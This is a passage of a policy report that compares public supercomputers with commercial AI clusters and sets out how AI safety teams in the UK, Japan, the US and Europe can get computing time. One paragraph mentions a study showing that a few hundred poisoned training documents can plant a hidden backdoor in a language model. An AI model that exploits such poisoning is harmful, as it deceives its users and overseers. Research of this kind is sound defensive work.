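| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 113 days | 26 days | 10 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | 204 days | 47 days | 18 hours |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 344 days | 80 days | 30 hours |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | 6.8 years | 1.6 years | 9 days |
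| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | – | 7.4 years | 1.7 years | 10 days |

By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it gives a training compute figure for 25 of them. Despite its 1.6% figure, JUPITER could match the training compute of 23 of those 25 within 90 days, all except Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3. Isambard-AI could match eight in the same time.

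The estimates are somewhat uncertain. Where a developer had released too little information, Epoch inferred the training FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose training FLOP it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The assumptions about JUPITER are generous as well. If its chips run at 78% of Nvidia's rated speed, as its official 64-bit peak suggests, the 90-day total drops to 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. With the full rated speed but 17% utilisation, the untuned average in the *InfraRSI* tests, the total is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at 17% utilisation, JUPITER could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months. Training in 8 bits would raise these totals by at most a factor of two, but companies can also train in 8 bits.

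The same number of FLOP can also produce models of different quality. Training methods have become more efficient, so a competent team using 2 × 10^25 FLOP today should get a better model than GPT-4 was in 2023. It is much less certain that a public research team could match a company's data and engineering. The team would also need computing time for experiments before the final run.

The closed models of 2026 have no published estimates of training compute. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses about 10^27 FLOP each for two of them, including Anthropic's Mythos. The commenter reasons, much as in the calculation above, that 300 MW of chips running in 8 bits for three months at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an outsider's guess based on likely hardware, not on any disclosure. If the guess is right, JUPITER would need about 3.4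 years to train such a model at 16 bits, or half that at 8 bits.

### How the gap moves

A public machine stays the same size once it is built, apart from occasional upgrades, while companies keep building larger clusters. When Isambard-AI opened in the summer of 2025, it was 1.8% of the size of the largest commercial site, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. It is now 0.4% of the size of today's largest. JUPITER was at 6% when it reached an exaflop in November 2025, and a year later it is at 1.6%.

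Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The newest figure, 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, fits this trend well. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, held the record in September 2024 with 100,000, and growth from that to the newest figure in 26 months is a doubling every 6.7 months. The power of the largest site has doubled more slowly, every ten months according to Epoch AI, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

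The gap between public and private capacity began well before these sites existed. In Epoch AI's broader data on AI supercomputers, total public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year from 2019 to 2025, and private capacity by a factor of 2.7.

Slow public procurement explains part of the gap. The UK government chose Bristol as the site for Isambard-AI in September 2023, and the technology secretary switched the machine on in July 2025 (Digital Health, *UK’s Compute Roadmap will harness AI to develop medical cures*, 2025). If the record size for commercial clusters doubles every seven months, it grows almost ninefold in those 22 months. At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land at the end of February 2025. By October the site had 278,000 H100-equivalents, about 51 times as many as Isambard-AI, and by June 2026 it had 1,112,000.

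Colossus 2 is an extreme case, though. SpaceXAI started with an existing building and put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of total power. Twenty-two months from choosing a site to a working machine is respectable by that standard. The biggest difference is money. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by the time it reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents. No government has spent close to that much on a single public research computer.

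### The UK's twenty-fold expansion

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030. The plan combines new supercomputers with rented cloud capacity, and the government is seeking private partners to help build and run some of it. Yearly investment is due to rise to over £300 million in 2029, so much of the capacity may arrive close to 2030.

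A twenty-fold increase over five years is equivalent to growing 1.8 times a year. Public capacity worldwide was already growing at that rate, which is far below the 3.3 times a year for the largest commercial site.

The roadmap doesn't state the precision of its 420-exaflop target, so the target's real size is unclear. If it is an 8-bit figure with sparsity, like Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops, it equals about 106,000 H100s. In 2030 the UK would then have, across several machines and clouds, roughly what Colossus 1 had on one site in September 2024. If the UK could use all of this as one cluster for 90 days, it could perform about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits, two-thirds of the estimate for Grok 4. Some newer chips also offer 4-bit arithmetic, and if the target is counted that way, fewer chips would meet it.

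The same roadmap includes up to £750 million for a general-purpose national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027. It is meant for AI work as well as simulation, and the government expects it to rank among today's top five.

The EU's plans are larger. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes 19 AI factories with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each and five "gigafactories" about four times that size. If every site reached its maximum, the total would be 975,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of what Colossus 2 has now, but the actual total could be much lower.

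### How far the trend can be trusted

The growth trend for the largest site is too uncertain to extend to 2030, so it can't show that public machines will be irrelevant by then. The seven-month doubling time rests on only ten observations. When Epoch's researchers varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Over four years, the low rate would multiply the largest site's size by 28 and the high rate by 677.

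Physical limits would probably constrain this growth in any case. The largest site in June 2025 had a capacity of 398 megawatts. If the capacity of the largest site doubled every ten months, it would reach about 25 gigawatts after five years, more than twice New York City's peak demand.

Construction schedules also slip. In June 2026 Epoch expected Meta's Prometheus to reach a million H100-equivalents by October, but in its newest ranking the site is at 770,000. New Carlisle reached about 820,000 in October instead of June. In late October Epoch cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million. Colossus 2, however, has already exceeded Epoch's June estimate by a third.

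Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expects growth to return to the trend. Public machines could hold their relative position for some months, particularly if the new European ones arrive on time. Up to 2028, it is safer to assume that the gap will widen. Estimates beyond that depend more on finance, power and chip supply than on past doubling times.

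### Matching frontier models and studying them

The gap matters most to teams that want to train their own frontier models. Many safety researchers instead want to study models that others have trained, which takes far less computing power.

Running a billion tokens of test material through Llama 3 405B takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. This is about 1/47,000 of the compute used to train the model. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, but even at 10% utilisation the job needs about 2,300 GPU-hours, or 25 minutes on the whole of Isambard-AI. Training the model further on another billion tokens takes three times as much arithmetic, but at 30% utilisation it needs the same number of GPU-hours.

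For closed models, the obstacle is getting the parameters. If SpaceXAI kept Grok 4's parameters to itself, researchers could not examine the model's internals even with ten times the shared computing capacity.

Scale matters again for experiments on training itself, such as filtering the training text, because they train and compare at least two models. Two runs the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of JUPITER for almost three and a half years, so these experiments have to use smaller models. A tenth of JUPITER for a year could train about 1,300 models the size of those O'Brien and colleagues used, or one model with slightly more computing than was used to train GPT-4.

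A remedy that works on small models may fail on a much larger one. Researchers can repeat an experiment at several sizes to see whether the effect holds as the models grow. If it does, it is more reasonable to expect the same result at the frontier, but it would still be an extrapolation from the largest model a public machine can train to the ones companies are selling.

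## Who gets time on national machines, and would a foreign safety team qualify?

Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, so it can supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. The largest award open to outside researchers in the UK in 2026 was 1.4 million GPU-hours, which is about 3% of that total, or just under 11 days of the whole machine. At 40% utilisation, the award would provide about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4.

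An ordinary applicant in the UK therefore can't get close to the tenth of a machine assumed in the JUPITER example. Still, 1.4 million GPU-hours would train about 95 of the 7-billion-parameter models described earlier, or 47 if training takes twice the estimated hours. That is enough for many safety experiments, if the team is allowed to apply.

### The British routes

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, runs most of the applications with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). A separate government unit, Sovereign AI, picks start-ups to support.

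| Route | Who may apply | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK-based researchers in universities, companies, charities and other bodies | 10,000 | 3 months | Brief official review, then a partial lottery |
| Rapid Access | UK-registered small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 | 3 months | Brief official review |
| AI Open Access (closed in July 2026) | UK-based researchers and AI developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Review by other applicants, then a partial lottery |
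| Sovereign AI | UK start-ups | up to 1 million | – | Choice by the unit, on strategic grounds |

UKRI's notice *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* gives the terms of the two smallest routes, with a separate version for each. Since 15 October 2026, applicants have been able to choose between Isambard-AI and Zenith, which replaced Dawn.

Gateway suits first-time users and trial runs. An official checks that the project fits the programme, has clear outputs and supports government priorities. Every two weeks, officials allocate the available time, giving priority to people who haven't used the machines before. UKRI aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply. Unsuccessful applicants must apply again.

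A Gateway project that has used over 90% of its hours can make one request for 50% more, bringing the maximum to 15,000 GPU-hours. That is barely enough to train one 7-billion-parameter model, so Gateway would support little more than a pilot.

Rapid Access is faster. UKRI aims to give companies access within two weeks, but only for developing AI products before they go on sale. A university group or a foreign non-profit can't use it.

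UKRI made its larger awards considerably bigger during 2026. The Innovator route, which closed in January, had a budget of 2 million GPU-hours and a cap of 150,000 per request. The Open Access call that followed had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours and a cap more than nine times as high. That budget would cover only five awards of the maximum size, or 160 of the minimum size.

A minister confirmed in February 2026 that computing time is free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and smaller companies, in an answer that Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces. Businesses must still cover some of the project's other costs. In a small company's feasibility study, for example, the computing award may make up at most 70% of the eligible costs, so a company with an award valued at £70,000 must cover at least £30,000 of other costs, such as software development. The limit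 falls to 45% for work closer to a finished product.

Academic organisations are exempt from this rule. An independent safety institute should check early how UKRI would classify it, because only research organisations may apply for fundamental research, and other non-academic bodies have to show matching costs.

The main obstacle for foreigners is a rule in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government's overview of the programme, that all projects must "be conducted in the UK" and aim to deliver benefits there. An earlier call, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, required applicants themselves to stay UK-based for the whole project.

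Foreign colleagues can apparently take some part in Gateway projects, since UKRI expects due diligence on international collaborations. But the notices don't specify how much of the work a colleague abroad may do, or whether logging in from another country counts as conducting the project in that country. A team should get written answers to both questions before it designs an experiment around the machine.

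### Review by rivals, and a draw

UKRI had applicants to the Open Access call review one another's proposals, a method it calls distributed peer review. Each applicant scores up to five proposals, according to the government's *AI open access call*. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* gives them three or four weeks. Missing the deadline automatically disqualifies the reviewer's own application, and consistently poor reviews can also disqualify it, according to UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025), the guidance for the Innovator route.

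Applicants reviewing proposals might mark their rivals down, so UKRI divides the applications into pools, each with its own share of the budget, and sends reviewers proposals from a pool they are not competing in. A low score then can't improve the reviewer's own chances.

After scoring, UKRI sorts the applications into three tiers. The top tier gets time first, and the middle tier shares whatever remains. If there isn't enough for everyone in a tier, UKRI can decide partly by lot. Suppose a pool has 2 million GPU-hours and top-tier applicants request 1.5 million. All of their projects can go ahead, and UKRI can use a draw to allocate the other 500,000 within the middle tier. If top-tier applicants request 3 million, some of them lose the draw and the middle tier gets nothing.

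This system is reasonable for choosing among many similar projects, since reviewers can't reliably rank proposals of almost equal quality. It is less suitable for a safety team that needs computing time by a certain date. The reviewers may also be poor judges of the team's work, because in a call about fusion, materials and medicine, many of them will be specialists in those fields. For the earlier *AIRR compute opportunity AI for Science*, the government appointed an independent expert panel instead. Applicants also have to show their plans to other applicants, including companies, which could be a problem for work on dangerous capabilities.

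Winning an award doesn't guarantee uninterrupted use. Open Access projects have usage quotas, so a team may not be able to use a year's hours all at once. UKRI and BIST can also pause any project to make room for high-priority work or urgent national needs. The UK government's compute roadmap gives public health threats and security scenarios as examples of these needs. UKRI and BIST promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. A long training run can survive a pause if the team has saved checkpoints, but a pause may derail a study with a deadline, such as testing a model before its release.

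Sovereign AI works more like an investor. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that it offers start-ups investment, fast visas and up to 1 million GPU-hours each. According to Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page, applicants must do substantive AI research in the UK, and the unit assesses their strategic relevance, growth plans, technical quality and need for computing. Its focus areas include "trust & assurance", so a British company that tests AI systems might qualify.

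In one of the first awards, the London start-up Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model, and in return the programme's venture arm obtained an option to join Cosine's next funding round (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). A non-profit safety group would be an odd candidate for such an award because it has no shares to offer and no product to sell.

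### Where safety research fits

Safety was one of the original reasons for building Isambard-AI. The 2023 grant terms, in Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 4*, include support for "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". UKRI's later call for pilot projects, *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, gave AI safety as an example of the basic research UKRI wanted.

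The 2026 Open Access call has different priorities: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety is not on the list. A safety team could try to apply under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms and software tools. But the first assessment criterion is fit with the priorities, and a project that fits loosely will probably score lower than one that fits exactly. A safety project would fit Gateway more easily, since its suggested topics include algorithms that resist attacks and whose decisions can be explained.

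One explanation for the change is that safety research now has its own route to computing time. In the compute roadmap, the UK government promised the AI Security Institute a dedicated track on the national machines for testing models, red-teaming (trying to make them misbehave) and analysing frontier risks. The institute decides how to use this capacity, so it doesn't have to compete with cancer researchers or enter a lottery.

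Neither the roadmap's chapter on allocation nor UKRI's notices give the size of this track. The Open Access budget is about 17% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. The rest has to cover the institute, Sovereign AI, the small routes and maintenance, but these documents don't say how it is divided, so the institute's share could be 2% of the machine or 20%.

The track is in use. In *Node to Node*, a Bristol Centre for Supercomputing podcast for the machine's first anniversary, the speakers discuss two studies by the institute. One, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a few hundred malicious documents in the training text can be enough to plant a hidden fault in a language model. The other tested whether stories about helpful or hostile AI in the training text influence how a model later behaves. Both studies required training models, which outside safety researchers would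 also want to do.

The first study also suggests that a foreign team could get access by partnering with the institute. Anthropic, an American company, was the institute's partner in that study, though the speakers don't explain whose staff used the machine. The UK rule on where projects take place may also apply to this track. Even so, a foreign team with a good idea would probably do better to approach the institute than to enter an open call on fusion and medicine, although its access would then depend on one government body's interest in its work.

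### How crowded is the machine?

Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, said on its podcast in mid-2026 that Isambard-AI is "full all the time now". A government official on the same podcast said it still had spare capacity a few months earlier. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* counts about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the first year, and reports that every call for access was oversubscribed.

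The best figure for the excess demand comes from the start-up route. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. That would fill all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months. The average request was roughly 335,000 GPU-hours.

These numbers probably exaggerate the real need. When computing time is free, a start-up has little reason to request less than it might use. The Bristol centre also wants to build a larger machine, so it has an interest in advertising demand. But even if the start-ups needed only a quarter of what they asked for, they would take up more than a third of Isambard-AI for a year. The announcements from the centre and UKRI don't give success rates, which would be the most useful measure for an applicant.

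The government responded by doubling the time available to start-ups. On a full machine, extra hours for one group have to come from another, at least until new capacity such as Zenith is available. Safety researchers outside the AI Security Institute are not well placed to compete for time because they have neither a named priority nor a dedicated share.

### Japan sells time

Users of ABCI 3.0 buy points and spend them on computing, so access depends partly on payment, whereas the UK uses panels and lotteries to allocate time. Organisations can pay the standard rate or apply for a discount under the terms set out in ABCI's *Development Acceleration Use*.

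An applicant must meet three conditions to get the discount. Its work must serve one of the listed purposes, which include developing advanced AI models and "evaluation of cutting-edge AI technology by public institutions". The second of these fits the work of a government safety institute. The applicant must also agree to publicity, and it must either be a university, public body or non-profit located in Japan, or be working on a project with public research funding.

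The funding condition doesn't specify Japanese funds, so a foreign university with a public grant might qualify on paper. It would be sensible to ask before relying on this.

ABCI sets stricter rules on reporting results than the UK's call notices, which leave the detailed conditions to the offer letter. It publishes each discounted project's name, organisation and responsible person, and the annual report that the team must submit by the end of April. Users must also tell ABCI in advance about presentations and press releases, and acknowledge the machine in their papers. Most academic safety teams could accept these terms, but a team studying how to remove a model's safeguards would have to write its public report carefully.

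In 2026 ABCI added a programme for large reservations. ABCI's *Advance Notice* sets a minimum of 32 servers for 90 consecutive days, between July 2026 and the end of March 2027. With eight GPUs in each server, that is:

32 × 8 × 24 × 90 = 552,960 GPU-hours

This would be enough to train 37 of the 7-billion-parameter models, but it is only about 4% of ABCI's servers and 1% of the GPU-hours ABCI could supply in a year. The programme lowers the usual discounted reservation rate from 270 points per server per day to 229.5, so the smallest possible booking costs 660,960 points instead of 777,600. A 90-day booking this year has to start by 31 December.

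The programme has two drawbacks for safety research. ABCI designed it for developers who want to improve the performance of general-purpose models over a long period, and explicitly not for experimental or short-term use. A safety team with uneven demand would also pay for many idle days, so the ordinary discounted service would suit it better.

AIST's *Terms of Use for the Shared High-Performance Computer, ABCI* (2018) require users to live in Japan unless the institute permits otherwise under export-control law. The person in charge of each group with a non-resident member completes a checklist about the members' countries, employers and any military or weapons links. A researcher who lives in Tokyo but has a second post at an organisation abroad counts as a non-resident.

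Those terms govern AIST's own research units and were last amended in August 2020, before ABCI 3.0 existed. Outside organisations sign a different contract, but the same export-control law applies to everyone in Japan, so a foreign member of an outside team should expect similar questions. The terms also let a partner in a joint research contract with AIST lead a group of users, which may be the simplest way to get access for a foreign institute with money and a willing Japanese collaborator.

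Like the UK, AIST reserves the right to interrupt users in an emergency, such as a natural disaster. It gives no refund for these interruptions.

### The United States and Switzerland

The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is the large scheme most open to foreigners. It has long accepted proposals led by researchers anywhere in the world. It distributes up to 60% of the available time on Frontier and Aurora through one competition a year, for projects of one to three years. Outside scientists judge the merit of each proposal, and the computing centres judge whether its software can use the machine well. The time is free for teams that publish their results, but foreign users must pass the laboratories' security checks.

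INCITE awards often run to hundreds of thousands of node-hours. Each Frontier node has four AMD MI250X chips, so 500,000 node-hours would be 2 million GPU-hours. Those chips are slower than Isambard-AI's, and at 16-bit precision the award would equal about 775,000 H100-hours. Even that is more than most safety experiments need, which makes it harder for them to qualify, because INCITE looks for problems that only a very large machine can solve. A team that wants to train 20 medium-sized models one after another would struggle to explain why it needs Frontier.

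The department's second scheme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), distributes up to 30% of the computing time in one-year awards that start each July. It concentrates on the department's missions, such as energy and national emergencies. A safety project would have to contribute to one of these, perhaps by testing the AI models the national laboratories use. A partner at one of those laboratories would make it much easier to argue that the project qualifies.

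Of the national programmes, the US National AI Research Resource is closest in subject to AI safety. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, combining time on public machines with cloud credits and other help from companies. Its first call for research projects was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. But it serves researchers and educators based in the US, so a foreign team would need a US-based lead. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run an operations centre, a step towards making the service permanent.

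The terms of access to American machines could change quickly. The Genesis Mission already takes about half of Lux, and if it takes a similar share of the older machines, less time will be left for open competitions.

Switzerland distributes time on Alps mainly through the national supercomputing centre's regular calls, which select projects on scientific merit and largely serve researchers at Swiss institutions. Time also goes to the Swiss AI Initiative, which the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL started in late 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps. Its researchers trained Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the earlier formula, this took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what the UK's largest open award could provide. A national project with political backing can evidently get far more computing time than an ordinary applicant.

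A foreign safety team's realistic way onto Alps is through an application led by a Swiss professor. Switzerland has also tried sharing computing time directly with other countries through the International Computation and AI Network, which it helped found in 2024. The network aims to give researchers in poorer countries access to machines such as Alps. It is a small scheme for development projects, but it shows that a government can give away computing time for a purpose beyond national research. The EuroHPC machines have their own rules for members and associated countries.

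### One team in three countries

Imagine a safety group of ten people. Five work for a non-profit institute in Toronto, three at a university in London and two at a university in Tokyo. One of the Londoners is a lecturer, senior enough to lead an academic application in the UK. The group wants to repeat the data-filtering experiment of O'Brien and colleagues with ten models of 7 billion parameters each. Training them would take about 147,500 GPU-hours, and the group requests 300,000 to allow for mistakes and slow software.

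| Route | Who could lead | Enough time? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | London | No, 3% of the request | Pilot only |
| UK Rapid Access | Nobody | No | Companies only |
| UK AI Open Access | London | Yes | Safety not a priority; work must take place in the UK |
| UK Sovereign AI | Nobody | Yes | Start-ups only |
| AI Security Institute's track | The institute | Unknown | Needs the institute's interest |
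| ABCI, discounted | Tokyo | Yes, if they can pay | Export checks on members abroad |
| ABCI, frontier programme | Tokyo | More than they need | Meant for improving model performance |
| INCITE | Any of the three | Yes | Must need a very large machine |
| ALCC | A US partner, in practice | Yes | Must serve the energy department's missions |
| National AI Research Resource | Nobody | Uncertain | No member in the US |
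| Alps | Nobody | Yes | No member in Switzerland |

INCITE is the only scheme here that clearly lets the Toronto institute lead, even though the institute employs half the team and may well have had the idea. Under the other schemes, the location of the lead's employer matters more than the quality of the experiment. If one of the Toronto researchers became a professor in Zurich, the team might be able to use Alps for the same experiment.

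The team's best chance in London is the next large UK call with broader priorities, if there is one. The lecturer could make the application easier to approve by having the London members run every job while their colleagues in Toronto and Tokyo help design the tests and analyse the results. This might satisfy the rule on conducting projects in the UK, but the three London members would have to do most of the technical work for a team of ten.

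The Tokyo members have the most dependable route to machine time, because a university in Japan qualifies for the discount and evaluating or modifying advanced models is a suitable purpose. The team would have to raise the money, and the eight members abroad would probably need clearance before logging in.

The programs also run on different schedules. A Gateway award could start within about a month. Under AIST's terms, ABCI points expire at the end of March, so the Tokyo members would have to finish by then or buy more. INCITE's competition normally closes in June for projects that start the following January, so a proposal written now would not get the team time on Frontier before 2028.

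Applying everywhere at once would raise the team's chance of getting some time, but planning to train half the models in Bristol and half in Kashiwa would be risky. If the London application lost the draw, the experiment would have only half of its comparisons. It would be safer to plan to train all ten models on ABCI, after using a Gateway award in Bristol to find the faults in the software.

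## How has Europe shared supercomputer time across borders?

For about 20 years, European countries have let one another's scientists use their supercomputers. At first, governments gave or swapped time on machines they already owned. Since 2018 the EU and national governments have bought machines together and divided the hours. In July 2026 they invited companies to build much larger sites and sell them computing time. Getting governments to agree on who pays has usually been harder than choosing which projects get time, and money is a large part of why the newest scheme keeps being delayed.

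### PRACE: four countries give, one committee awards

PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, started in 2010 as a non-profit association based in Brussels. France, Germany, Italy and Spain each promised computing time worth €100 million over five years on their largest machines. The first was JUGENE at Jülich, the centre that now runs JUPITER. Switzerland later became the fifth host. The other members, including the UK, offered no machine of that size and paid little more than a share of the association's running costs.

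PRACE used a pooled allocation, meaning that several countries pledged time on their machines and one process awarded it. Scientists applied to PRACE instead of to the country that owned the machine. Engineers at the host centre checked that the software would run well, outside scientists judged the research, and a committee ranked the proposals together. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* describes the selection as competitive peer review. An Irish chemist could compete on equal terms with a German one for time on a machine that German taxpayers had bought.

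The arrangement was very good for countries without a big machine, such as Britain, whose researchers regularly won time. The hosts had less reason to like it, because a host whose scientists won less time than it gave was subsidising its neighbours' research. The hosts' first commitment ended in 2015. They wanted the other members to pay more of the cost, and PRACE didn't begin its second phase until 2017.

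The single review proved useful in March 2020, when PRACE opened a fast-track call for COVID-19 research. PRACE decided on proposals in days or weeks, compared with months for an ordinary call. The hosts had already agreed to accept PRACE's judgement, so nobody had to negotiate a new treaty or new forms. The episode is less informative about ordinary times, because few people would have argued that their own project mattered more than COVID-19 research.

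PRACE also ran DECI (the Distributed European Computing Initiative), an exchange of time on smaller national machines that dated from 2005. Each country contributed some computing time, and its scientists could expect to win roughly as much abroad. EU officials call this *juste retour*, or fair return. Suppose a country gave 10 million hours and its scientists won 9 million elsewhere. Its scientists would have slightly less computing time overall, but a physicist whose program ran badly on the national machine could use one that suited it.

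Fair return keeps contributors from becoming permanent donors, which is what the hosts complained about in PRACE's main scheme. But it also means that a strong project from a country that gave little can lose to a weaker one from a country that gave a lot. This was tolerable in DECI because the awards were modest and most members had something to offer.

### EuroHPC: buying the machines together

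The EU and a group of European governments set up EuroHPC in 2018, which largely ended the quarrel over hosting by putting EU money into the machines. The EU budget pays part of the cost, the host country and its partners pay the rest, and computing time is split in similar proportions. EuroHPC controls 35% of the time on its mid-sized "petascale" machines and up to 50% on the larger "pre-exascale" ones, such as LUMI and Leonardo. The host country and its partners keep the rest.

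Several countries can jointly fund the host's side of a supercomputer, as they did with LUMI. Finland houses the machine but shared the national half of the cost with ten other countries, and they divide their hours according to what each contributed. A country that covered a tenth of the group's costs would control about 5% of LUMI's time and could award it by its own rules.

Time on each computer is therefore divided partly by merit and partly by fair return. Each contributing country has a guaranteed portion for its own scientists, so Finland, for example, can't lose the whole of LUMI to foreign users. The EU's portion is allocated through one review open to everyone eligible, so scientists in a small country that paid nothing towards LUMI can still win time on it. This arrangement is probably the most useful thing Europe has worked out about sharing computers, but it depends on a central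 budget large enough to buy up to half of each one.

Proposals could still be judged the same way after the change of ownership. PRACE ran the peer review for EuroHPC when the first jointly bought machines opened, and EuroHPC took it over at the end of 2022.

These are large amounts of computing time for safety research. Running continuously, Leonardo's 13,824 GPUs could supply about 121 million GPU-hours a year, and the EU's half is about 60 million. ADR Association (2025) reports that up to 30% of EuroHPC's share may go to companies for AI innovation. On Leonardo, that would be up to 18 million GPU-hours a year, though its chips have only about a third of an H100's speed.

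### The current routes to EuroHPC time

EuroHPC grants supercomputer time through one set of routes for companies that develop AI, another for research that uses AI, and an older set for scientific computing in general.

| Access mode | Who it is for | Size of award | Length | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and new users in industry | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
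| Fast Lane | Small companies with some experience | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3 to 12 months | About 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Universities, institutes, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | Within 1 month of a cut-off date |
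| Regular | Large scientific or commercial projects | – | 12 months | Within 4 months of the deadline |
| Extreme Scale | The most demanding projects | – | 12 months | Within 6 months of the deadline |

EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and *AI Factories Access Calls* both set the boundary between Fast Lane and Large Scale at 50,000 hours. The other award sizes come from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a set of slides from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. IT4Innovations also lists the decision times for the Regular and Extreme Scale modes.

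The three industrial modes are free for small companies and start-ups that work on AI, while other industrial users can pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. Playground and Fast Lane are quick because EuroHPC JU handles requests in order of arrival and skips scientific review. For Playground, it checks only eligibility and technical fit. Large Scale applications go through an evaluation, with two cut-off dates a month.

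According to ADR Association's slides, some start-ups that have won support from the EIC Accelerator, an EU grant and investment programme, get computing time without further evaluation and ahead of others. EuroHPC accepts the other EU body's earlier assessment of them.

Fast Lane's maximum of 50,000 GPU-hours is enough to train three of the 7-billion-parameter models from the earlier examples on H100s, but only one on Leonardo's older chips. Large Scale's top award is 70% bigger than the largest award open to outside researchers in the UK in 2026. A start-up that sells safety testing could apply for it, but a university or non-profit institute could not.

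Academic safety researchers would use the AI for Science access mode. EuroHPC JU (2025) says the mode supports research that relies on AI models, with an emphasis on "ethical" AI and on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models). Safety work fits that description better than it fits the priorities of the last large British call. The mode had six cut-off dates in 2026, the last on 11 December. After each one, engineers check whether the projects can run, outside experts review their quality, and successful teams get access within a month.

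### The three-country team applies to Barcelona

The team from Toronto, London and Tokyo wanted 300,000 GPU-hours to train ten models. On a machine with four GPUs per node, that is 75,000 node-hours, which is within the AI for Science range. The UK is on the list of eligible countries, so the London lecturer could lead.

Whether the experiment fits within a maximum award would depend on the machine. The training needs about 147,500 hours on H100s, so MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona could do it with half the award to spare. The same work would take about 381,000 GPU-hours on LUMI and 468,000 on Leonardo, both more than the maximum award of 360,000. EuroHPC warns that parts of its machines may be unavailable when demand is high, and it gives awards in the order applications arrive. A team that needs MareNostrum 5 should therefore apply early in the two-month cycle.

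The maximum is also uncertain. IT4Innovations' *Get access* gives the same range as the slides, 20,000 to 90,000, but in GPU-hours. The slides are more likely to be right, because EuroHPC's call lists its resources in node-hours. If *Get access* is correct, the largest award would train only six of the ten models, with almost no computing time left for mistakes.

Even so, Barcelona looks like a better prospect than Bristol for this team, because the subject fits and applicants know the deadlines a year ahead. Computing time there is also free, unlike on ABCI.

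But EuroHPC awards this time for open science, so the team has to make its results openly available and submit a report at the end. The openness requirement is much better suited to a study of filtered training text than to a study of how to strip the safeguards from a model.

Six months is short for a team that wants to train some models, examine them for two months and then train more. The older Regular mode lasts a year, but applicants may wait four months for an answer. Extreme Scale applicants may wait six months, and the model they planned to study could be out of date by then.

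### The gigafactories: buying time from companies

The EU's planned AI gigafactories would make governments customers instead of owners, because private consortia will build and run them. A gigafactory is a data centre with at least three or four times as many advanced AI chips as JUPITER. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the document that bidders must follow, estimates that each site will cost €4 billion to €5 billion or more.

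EuroHPC and a group of national governments will buy computing time under a joint agreement from companies that win a competition. EuroHPC runs the competition and signs the contracts on behalf of all the buyers, so each company deals only with EuroHPC. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria* (2026) reports that 18 EU member states have joined the purchase.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
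|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
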